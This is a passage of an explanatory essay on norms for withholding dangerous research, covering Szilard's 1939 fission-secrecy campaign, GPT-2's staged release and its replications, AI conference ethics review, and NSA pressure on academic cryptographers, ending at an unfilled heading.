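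Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The groups can talk before anyone acts, though this is awkward when discussing the finding would spread it. A group can also demand stronger evidence than it would if it were alone. In one version of the model, each of two groups should publish only if it estimates the value at 0.54 or more, and with four groups the threshold rises to 1. The groups can also agree to follow a majority vote, even if some still disagree privately. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias toward publishing, though Bostrom and colleagues don't expect people to adopt it.

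Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own proposal. Many people who acted alone against the wishes of their peers did a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of the people with access to those documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that in the past other pressures held dissenters back. They suspect those pressures are now weak in science, where researchers win prizes for being original and for being first. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted on an online forum, takes up their concession that many people did good by acting alone.

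Their model also shows how a norm of withholding could block too much. If any one member of a group can block publication, the most pessimistic member decides. Suppose a laboratory sends its papers to five reviewers, each of whom can veto a paper and has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless one. The reviewers will block about 23% of the harmless papers. A majority vote would avoid most of these mistakes.

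### How long a secret lasts

So far, only groups that already have the result could publish it, but others may soon find it independently. Because of this rediscovery, a norm of withholding usually only delays publication, and the length of the delay depends mainly on how many capable groups are outside the norm.

Suppose that n groups outside the norm are looking for the result and that, following Commey's assumption of constant rates, each finds it at a rate of r per year. Their combined rate is nr, so the chance that none of them has found it after t years is e^(−nrt), and the average wait until one of them does is 1/(nr) years. With r = 0.25, a group working alone would need four years on average.

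If the manufacturers take nine months to repair their controllers, the chances that the water-pump team's secret will last until then are as follows.

| Groups outside the norm | Average delay | Chance that the secret lasts nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 months | 22% |
| 4 | 1 year | 47% |
| 2 | 2 years | 69% |
| 1 | 4 years | 83% |

Persuading one of eight outsiders to join the norm adds about 26 days to the average delay, while persuading one of two adds two years. In the earlier example, where four of the twenty laboratories stayed outside, the average delay would be a year.

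These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured r for dangerous AI findings. The calculation assumes that the outsiders work independently, are equally capable and publish as soon as they succeed, and that nobody inside the norm leaks the result. It also assumes that the search never gets easier. In AI it usually does, as computing gets cheaper and related papers appear, so the four-year figure is probably the least realistic. The time open-weight models take to catch up with the strongest closed ones gives a rough idea of how fast outsiders can move. Announcing that a result exists may also speed up the search, and other researchers have already reproduced quantum circuits that Google withheld.

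If the outsiders differ in ability, nr becomes the sum of their separate rates. Suppose one strong laboratory would find the result at a rate of 1 per year and seven weaker ones at 0.05 each. The average delay is then about nine months. Recruiting all seven weaker laboratories would extend it to a year, but recruiting only the strong one would extend it to almost three years, which makes the strong laboratory a critical actor in this example.

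A delay is useful if somebody uses the time to reduce the danger. Nine months are valuable to the water-pump team if the manufacturers know about the flaw and are fixing it, but worth very little if nobody has told them. A delay can also be useful when the danger is temporary, as in a war. Manley (1950), a Los Alamos physicist who worked on declassification, quoted a committee that did not believe concealing scientific information could protect the United States in the long term. That view is compatible with thinking that concealment might protect the country for a year or two.

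### Szilard's appeal for silence

Physicists faced this problem in 1939. When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split and release energy, a process called fission. If the split also releases enough neutrons, they can split other nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. German and Austrian scientists had discovered fission in December 1938, and Europe was close to war.

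The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about chain reactions in 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that he patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent.

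By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. "Nuts!" said Fermi, who thought a chain reaction unlikely. On February 2, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was also studying fission, to say that he might soon send a cable about withholding results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy, so the French had good reason to think that he would publish.

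By the middle of March both teams had found that fission releases neutrons. The French published the finding in *Nature*. The Columbia physicists had already sent their own papers to the *Physical Review*, but Szilard and his friend Edward Teller wanted to stop their publication. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality but agreed to abide by the majority, and the journal held the papers. After the French paper appeared, he thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released by each fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

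On March 31, Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf sent a telegram to Paris proposing a fairly complete publication norm. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first. The journals would delay printing them until it was safe, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Szilard argued that this would put pressure on any group that refused, because the others could read its papers while it couldn't read theirs.

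Support for the scheme grew quickly. Two prominent British physicists promised to help, and a team in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that physicists could keep important results from the military, but he went along. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined. The French were the main group that had not agreed.

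Joliot-Curie discussed the telegram at length with his colleagues and cabled on April 7 that his opinion was "to publish now." Weart gives several reasons for the refusal:

- Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy.
- The French could hardly believe that everyone would keep to such a pact. They might lose the credit, and with it their funding for work on nuclear power.
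- They had heard only from two Central European refugees. A letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American would have been more convincing.
- They doubted that anyone could keep privately circulated papers out of Germany and the Soviet Union.
- An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington team had already published the same discovery. The team had in fact seen a different and harmless kind of neutron.

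The second reason is the last-holdout problem, which affected even a team that was sincerely worried about Hitler. The third reason resembles Granovetter's point about friends. Weisskopf signed the telegram because he was close to one of Joliot-Curie's colleagues, but that friendship evidently had less influence than Fermi's silence.

The French paper of April 22 estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true number is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two others to the War Office. According to Weart, the paper led to official research programs in both countries, and the attempt at secrecy failed after "coming within an inch of success."

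That may overstate how much Joliot-Curie could have prevented. Weart writes that only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment. But Bostrom and colleagues write that the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat also noticed in 1939 that fission releases extra neutrons, and at first resolved to tell nobody. A count of the people who have made a discovery can easily miss those who keep it to themselves. Weart's list of discoveries shows that between June 1939 and February 1940, scientists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out, but did not publish, that a reactor was possible given a suitable material to slow the neutrons. In the terms of the earlier calculation, r was high, and Szilard's scheme would probably have produced a delay of months.

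### The review committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and the *Physical Review* (1940) confirmed that it would hold the manuscript until he released it. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, because they had not yet made their names. The US government left decisions about publication to the scientists.

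Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had meanwhile found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked him to keep it secret. Later that year German scientists measured carbon's absorption themselves, wrongly concluded that it was too high, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

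This is the best evidence in the story that withholding one result can achieve something. It also shows a weakness in the rediscovery calculation, which assumes that a group looking for a result will eventually get it right. But withholding the result misled allies too. French scientists who had escaped to Britain were committed to heavy water, and the British followed their lead.

On June 15, 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter by two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had produced the element neptunium from uranium. This was the first step toward plutonium, which turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb. Louis Turner of Princeton had just withheld a paper predicting the later steps. McMillan and Abelson had failed to see that their work had anything to do with fission, so they were not defying anyone by publishing it. A norm that relies on authors to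 recognize their own dangerous findings will miss cases like this one, even when the authors mean well.

Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed a system in which someone other than the author would check papers. He persuaded a division of the National Research Council to set up a committee on publications and became chairman of its subcommittee on uranium. He recalled in the American Institute of Physics interview *Gregory Breit* (1975) that he called the subcommittee's subject isotopes because he didn't want to mention uranium. He also left Szilard out because some people were prejudiced against him.

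*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official 1945 history of the bomb project, describes the procedure. A journal editor who was unsure about a paper sent a copy to Breit, who usually circulated it to the subcommittee's members, and they decided whether the journal should print it. The arrangement was voluntary, and the report praises American scientists for their "complete cooperation." It also mentions that most physicists soon went into war work, which reduced the number of papers almost to zero, so the committee had to restrain ambitious authors for only a fairly short time.

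Some features of this successful system were already part of the one that failed. The telegram of 1939 had promised authors a record of who came first, and the editor of the main American journal had been willing to help. Three other things had changed:

- Germany was defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure, but that he now felt "essentially on a war basis."
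- Joliot-Curie's team could no longer publish first. The war had silenced the European groups that had been the Americans' main competitors, so an American who withheld a paper was much less likely to lose the credit to a foreigner.
- The request came from a committee of the country's leading scientific body, after a published letter had shown everyone what could slip through.

The war caused the first two changes, which no campaigner could have arranged. The third is easier to imitate, but it is hard to say how much it would have achieved in peacetime. The French reply does suggest that a request from more prominent people might have worked better, even in 1939.

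The authors did get credit. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) reports that in 1946 Tate prepared 18 withheld letters and articles for publication, including two papers on the discovery of plutonium that the journal had received in early 1941. Two of the discoverers, McMillan and Glenn Seaborg, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951.

### What the missing papers gave away

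Soviet physicists were outside the American arrangement. Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, was serving in the Soviet military when he tried to catch up on the foreign journals. According to Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. He concluded that the subject had become secret because those countries were working on a bomb. The Nuclear Museum describes his 1942 letter to the physicist Igor Kurchatov, which included pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov didn't reply, Flerov wrote to Stalin.

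Flerov's letter may not have had much effect. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains that a spy had already sent Moscow a British report in October 1941 concluding that a bomb was feasible. Soviet officials did nothing with it at first, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because the head of the secret police suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after information about German work had reached him by another route. Holloway does not credit Flerov with the decision. The Americans' publication norm could not stop spies, and Soviet physicists could make progress without espionage. Before the German invasion, two of them had used a published paper by Rudolf Peierls to calculate that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of material.

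Flerov's inference was still sound, and others could have made it more easily by reading TIME, which reported that American scientific bodies had announced voluntary censorship and that the *Physical Review* was appearing once a month instead of twice because there was so little new research that wasn't secret. Breit had kept the word uranium out of his subcommittee's name, but he could not hide the missing papers. An AI laboratory that had published regularly on one technique and suddenly stopped would give its competitors a similar clue about where to look.

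## Persuasion: GPT-2 and the first proposals in AI

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and listed the parts it was withholding, seeking the attention that Breit had tried to avoid. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), called the decision an experiment and invited other researchers to discuss it. OpenAI was therefore trying to start a norm as well as withhold a model. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, described OpenAI as a norm entrepreneur and thought it was already influencing others. Crootof, a law professor, was not completely detached, since OpenAI had thanked her for comments on a draft of its announcement.

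### Nine months of staged release

GPT-2 had learned from eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for several paragraphs, and on familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus about half of its attempts were reasonable. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI published a paper, code for generating text and a version of the model less than a tenth of the full size. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions.

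OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It admitted that it wasn't sure it was right to withhold the full model, and that some researchers could already reproduce it. It hoped only to limit how many organizations would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss such systems. Over the next nine months it released larger and larger versions.

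| Month in 2019 | Largest version open to everyone | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A report on the experiment and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's output |

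OpenAI justified the May release partly by observing that many groups could already train a model of that size. It also began sharing the larger versions with selected partners. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's articles, and a center at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use the model. Researchers at the University of Oregon studied its biases, and researchers at the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect its text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, describes extensive negotiations over the legal agreements and concludes that no standard way of sharing a model would suit everyone.

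The partners found some reasons for concern. In one group of readers at Cornell, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had helped select GPT-2's samples. The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists.

OpenAI nevertheless released the full model on November 5 (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019). Readers had rated its text's credibility at an average of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the August version. OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far." Other organizations had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

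It is hard to tell from the lack of misuse whether the caution was worthwhile, because OpenAI would have seen the same thing whether the model was harmless or the delay had helped. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not observe the most skilled attackers. On public forums, Solaiman and colleagues did find people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, most of whom knew little about the technology. They attributed these discussions, which had declined by mid-May, to the media attention that followed the February announcement. So the announcement seems to have created a little of the interest that OpenAI was worried about.

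### Two student replications

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own model with 1.5 billion parameters and said he would release it on July 1. He published a long defense of this plan and asked readers to change his mind. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an online account of the episode, reports that three OpenAI employees talked with him for an hour without convincing him. He then spoke with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, and decided not to release the model.

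Leahy still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2, but an argument about future models changed his mind. The argument was that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and by then researchers needed to be used to respecting one another's safety concerns. Finnemore and Sikkink place this sort of persuasion at the start of a norm's development, and it worked on Leahy even though he thought the norm was unnecessary in his own case. But he didn't have to give up much, because his model turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released. In an *Addendum* he conceded that releasing his model would have had less effect than releasing the original, but he thought that releasing it would still undermine his message.

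Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before, made the opposite decision. After OpenAI's August release, they and their colleagues announced a full-sized replica of GPT-2 in *OpenGPT-2* and put its weights online. They estimated that the computing would cost about $50,000 at commercial prices. Since so many other people could replicate the model, they saw little point in withholding it, and they argued that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

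The Brown students also had unintended help from the developers of GROVER, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. GROVER's developers had followed OpenAI's example by withholding their largest version at first, but they published their code, and the students saved a lot of work by modifying it. The students also tried several times, without success, to contact OpenAI's researchers with technical questions, whereas OpenAI had contacted Leahy almost immediately. Google supplied computing for both replications, so it could probably have delayed either of them by refusing.

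In August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a full-sized version. It concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible." That coordination was fragile because a single group could end it, as the Brown release did. Because OpenAI had withheld its training data, the Brown students had also built a substitute dataset, which people were still downloading almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

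### What the critics objected to

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, was among those calling the decision a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had let some journalists try the full model while refusing access to academics. The journalists wrote headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse," and other researchers could not check whether they were justified. OpenAI had published only a short list of risks, which the EFF did not consider a serious assessment.

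Another objection was that withholding hurt the wrong people. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, argued that it penalized students and academics with few resources but hardly slowed malicious groups, because they could work from the published ideas. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) pointed out that GPT-2 differed from its predecessor mainly in scale. It had about ten times as many parameters as the earlier model, which OpenAI had trained in a month on eight graphics processors. Reproducing GPT-2 therefore took money more than insight. Withholding could still be useful, but the delay mostly affected people without money.

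Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, made a more general argument in the magazine's open letter *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. He argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power when everyone knows about them. Photoshop, for example, did little damage because people learned not to trust photographs. Zhang thought OpenAI should commit to a release date if it still wanted a delay.

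Zhang's argument works better for photographs than for phishing, which still succeeds even though most people have heard of it. The argument is also not an objection to withholding the most dangerous work, because a model that can break into water pumps is destructive by his definition. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Zhang, challenged the widespread belief that access to AI is always good.

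The EFF also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure," which comes from software security. Someone who finds a software flaw keeps it quiet until the manufacturer fixes it, but no manufacturer could fix the public's willingness to believe fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for a full release. (Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe later compared the two fields more closely.) By November OpenAI had answered the complaint about the date, and its partners had given some academics access. It had a weaker answer to the EFF's other worry, that private laboratories already had commercial reasons to hide their data and code and that OpenAI had now given them a respectable excuse.

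### Who could enforce a rule

In early March 2019 the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner at which the guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary technology company. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes how the guests debated whether to publish inventions such as a system that finds software flaws automatically. The organizers then surveyed 20 researchers. One group thought openness was still best in almost all cases, another favored review before publication, and a third favored sharing within trusted groups. All three groups agreed that if the field was going to restrict research, everyone should follow the same rules. The sample was small and unscientific, but their agreement makes sense given the last-holdout problem.

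The Partnership on AI followed this in 2021 with *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which recommends that researchers discuss the possible consequences of their work in their papers, and that research leaders review those consequences early and praise people who identify problems. It also recommends that conferences and journals create a separate review process for risky papers. The Partnership could not require anyone to follow these recommendations.

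Conferences have more power, because researchers need them for their careers. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring a statement of each paper's "broader impact," including possible harms. Its call for papers, quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, allowed the conference to reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. The organizers used this power sparingly. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), ethics advisers considered 13 papers that had strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise their impact statements or remove problematic datasets, neither of which amounts to withholding a dangerous method.

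Authors could also declare that the requirement did not apply to them. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) found that 10% did so, rising to about a quarter in theory and optimization. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) lists other weaknesses of such statements, including a lack of guidance and pressure from authors' institutions.

The requirement lasted one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) announced in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that a list of questions about responsible research would replace it. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) explains that the conference still encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts but no longer required a separate statement. New ethics guidelines from NeurIPS (2021) included questions such as whether a dataset contained personal information or encoded bias against people of a particular race or gender. An author could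 answer all of these questions satisfactorily and still publish instructions for attacking a water utility.

Reviewers also disagreed about which papers raised ethical problems. In 2021 NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees as an experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that one committee flagged 23 of them for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three were on both lists.

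The new procedures spread to other venues. The computer-vision conference CVPR adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022, and ACL Rolling Review based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one. The chairs of ICLR, another large conference, screened 190 flagged papers in 2023, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). But conference review usually comes too late to keep anything secret. Researchers commonly post a paper online when they submit it, or earlier, and the conference then takes months to decide. A rejection may hurt the author's career, but anyone who wants the method can still download the paper. OpenAI put the GPT-2 paper on its own website, so no conference had a chance to object.

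The power to reject papers may still influence what researchers do next. In interviews for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), people who run security and privacy conferences widely regarded this power as essential. A former chair argued that people inclined to act unethically have no incentive to behave ethically if conferences never reject papers on ethical grounds.

Other proposals concerned the period before a model's release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report on large models that others adapt for many purposes, suggested a neutral "staged release board." The board would choose who got early access to a model, so that outside auditors need not fear losing access if they embarrassed the developer. In May 2022 Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford called for shared norms on releasing such models and proposed a review board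 to handle researchers' requests for access. A month later OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published joint best practices for companies that deploy language models, including banning misuse in their terms of use and enforcing the ban.

| Proposal | Who could enforce it | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staged release | OpenAI, for its own models | Before each release |
| The Partnership on AI's recommendations | Nobody, unless a laboratory or conference adopted them | From the design of a project onward |
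| NeurIPS impact statements and checklist | The conference organizers, by rejecting a paper | After submission, when the paper is often online |
| The Stanford review boards | The boards, if developers agreed to obey them | Between training a model and releasing it |
| The three companies' best practices | Each company, by cutting off its customers | After launch |

None of these arrangements could have stopped the Brown students. They didn't need a conference's approval to post their weights, and they were not OpenAI customers.

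### What researchers wanted

The best evidence of researchers' own views comes from a survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). It ran from September 16 to October 13, 2019, shortly before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. The survey team contacted 3,030 people whose papers had appeared at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

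The survey defined pre-publication review as "a strong norm or policy" of discussing the ethics of publishing work that has some chance of adverse impacts. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to lead to changes, such as not publishing part of the research. Taking the burden into account, 20% of respondents strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed that research institutions should practice such review.

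Most respondents (84%) also said that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said this about the trained model. On average, respondents thought that sharing code, training data and models should be encouraged but not required. Answers from university and company researchers did not differ significantly.

These figures are limited evidence that researchers would withhold their work. Someone who agrees to an hour's discussion hasn't agreed to withhold anything, and the 78% who would not insist on sharing every model may have been thinking about inconvenience or company secrets. Respondents were also more likely than nonrespondents to work in universities and had fewer citations, so the survey may underrepresent the people who decide what large laboratories release.

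More importantly, the survey asked respondents only what they thought was right, while a social norm in Bicchieri's sense also depends on what people expect of one another. Most researchers could favor review and still believe that their colleagues would publish anyway. The survey also predates the commercial success of language models, which gave many of these researchers' employers a new reason for secrecy.

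### When caution is also profitable

OpenAI announced in March 2019, a month after presenting GPT-2, that it would change from a nonprofit into a "capped-profit" company. It offered its next model, GPT-3, only through a paid service that it controlled. In March 2023 it left the model's size, training data, hardware and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever told *The Verge* at the time that competition was the more important reason, though he expected safety to matter more later.

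Sutskever had anticipated such a change years before. In an early email reproduced on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2024), he wrote that OpenAI need not share its science as it got closer to building advanced AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, partly because it helped with recruitment. He also worried about others building unsafe AI, which undermines the claim that OpenAI invented its safety concerns once it had something to sell. But the email also shows that OpenAI's openness had been partly strategic.

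A norm is harder to establish when following it also makes money, because other people learn less from seeing someone comply. Suppose observers think a laboratory is equally likely to be sincerely worried about a model or interested only in profit. A sincere laboratory withholds the model nine times out of ten. If withholding loses money, a profit-seeking one might do so one time in ten, so observers who see a laboratory withhold can be 90% confident that it is sincere. If withholding makes money, both kinds might do it nine times out of ten, so observers who see it still think the laboratory is equally likely to be either kind. These invented numbers show why GPT-4's secrecy did so little to convince skeptics that the model was dangerous.

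Withholding work also hurts some researchers more than others. A company that sells access to its models can keep its customers without releasing the weights, but an academic who withholds a paper may have nothing else to show for a year's work.

Companies can also have a financial reason to be open. In October 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told its board in an email that he wanted to release a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before a competitor did. He expected this to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and to make it harder for new efforts to get funding (quoted from court records in Willison, 2026). A company that withholds weights only while withholding them is profitable will release them when a strategy like this looks better.

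But a norm spreads more easily when it doesn't require a sacrifice, as the land-mine ban showed. Companies that make money from private weights need little persuading to keep them private, and they have less reason to fear that a similar company will publish first. OpenAI held back GPT-2 for nine months as a public-spirited experiment. Its commercial secrecy over GPT-3 lasted longer, and more than two years passed between that model's announcement and the open publication of comparable models, though the cost of training such a model probably explains a lot of that delay.

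But the reply applies mainly to companies that sell access. Developers who give their models away and academics who need publications still have to sacrifice something to withhold their work, and they are the people who most need persuading. Self-interest can make withholding common among the companies while making their arguments for it less convincing to everyone else.

Crootof calls this the "pretext problem." She answers that laboratories can explain what a system does and why they are withholding parts of it, so that others can criticize bad excuses and refine the norm. The GPT-4 report made such criticism difficult because it gave two reasons for a whole list of omissions, and readers could not tell which details OpenAI would have published if it had no competitors. A laboratory could give a separate reason for each omission, or make its concern more believable by doing something unprofitable.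 OpenAI's concern about GPT-2 looks fairly sincere by this standard, because a company that only wanted to protect a trade secret would not have released the full model nine months later.

### How far the attempt got

Some other developers followed OpenAI's example in 2019. Hugging Face, a company that builds tools for language models, limited the release of a chatbot, and GROVER's developers were partly following OpenAI's argument when they held back their largest version. AI21 Labs released a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, reasoning that it was "equivalent in size" to the public versions of GROVER and GPT-2. That justification is some of the best evidence of an emerging norm, because AI21 accepted that it should limit its own release in line with the limits other laboratories had set on theirs. The Brown students also felt they had to explain why they were publishing.

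This is still the first stage of the life cycle. There were few followers, and most of them were responding to one model over a few months. That autumn, Salesforce published a large language model called CTRL with an analysis of its social implications, so it adopted the practice of discussing a model's implications but not that of withholding the model. The conferences likewise required authors to consider possible harms but rarely to withhold anything. Crootof expected imperfect results because "all norms enjoy only limited compliance," but withholding needs more compliance than most norms do.

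Developers continued to use staged release, but it did not become an obligation. In 2022 Stability AI gave people access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights, which leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Anthropic, which sells access to its models, also tried to be cautious when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. OpenAI's own commitment had weakened by then. When someone asked about releasing model weights in February 2025, Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history," but that not everyone at OpenAI agreed (Willison, 2025).

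## Voluntary review before publication: the cryptography case

In the late 1970s, academic cryptographers had to deal with the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign governments' communications and protects the American government's own. Unlike the AI conferences, the NSA had both the ability to judge which papers were too dangerous to publish and the wish to suppress them. It asked researchers to let it read their papers before publication, and many agreed.

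### Why the NSA wanted restraint

With traditional codes, two people who want to write to each other privately first need a safe way to share a secret key. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way around this problem. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a practical version called RSA, and 7,000 people wrote to ask for the technical report.

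The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not used any classified material, but according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), it considered their technique classified, and "now it was out in the open." Wallerstein (1982) explains in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the government feared foreign governments might adopt codes the NSA couldn't break, notice weaknesses in the codes they already used, or learn something that helped them break American codes. The last danger was serious because governments keep encryption equipment for decades. Some American machines still in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

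Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director in the summer of 1977, was puzzled that academics cared about cryptography. As far as he knew, only governments and drug dealers were buying encryption. He went to California to ask, and researchers told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers and that the government wasn't going to do it for them. Hellman agreed that secrecy about codes had helped the Allies win the war, but he thought weak commercial cryptography had become a threat to national security. Withholding research would therefore hurt defenders directly, because a paper that could help a foreign ministry hide its messages could also help a bank protect its transfers.

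Hellman had earlier tried to avoid conflict with the NSA by asking its staff which areas of research to stay away from. They wouldn't tell him, perhaps because a list of forbidden topics would have revealed the agency's interests, but researchers can't follow a norm without knowing what it covers.

### A letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was planning a symposium at Cornell University that October. He warned that publishing on cryptography could violate arms export regulations, and that the institute and its authors might face prosecution. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* found out that he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA). Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarly work, citing a Senate committee's finding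 that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

The letter still had some effect. ACM (1994), a computing society's report on cryptography policy, recounts that the MIT researchers stopped distributing their paper while lawyers reviewed the matter. Stanford's lawyer thought publishing was legal and told Hellman that the university would defend him, but that it couldn't pay his fine or go to jail for him. He also advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own work, because the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. Hellman presented it for them while they stood on the stage, and the government took no action.

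The Justice Department later weakened Meyer's argument. In a memorandum of May 1978, the department concluded that the arms regulations were unconstitutional insofar as they required private-sector scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas (quoted in Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*). The memorandum was not binding, and the regulations stayed in force.

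The government had stronger legal power over patents. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him not to disclose the principles of his invention to anyone except federal agents, on pain of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason or end date, and did not tell him whether he could appeal. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell. Davida and the Seattle inventors protested, and newspapers took up their cases. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle order in October.

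### The voluntary scheme

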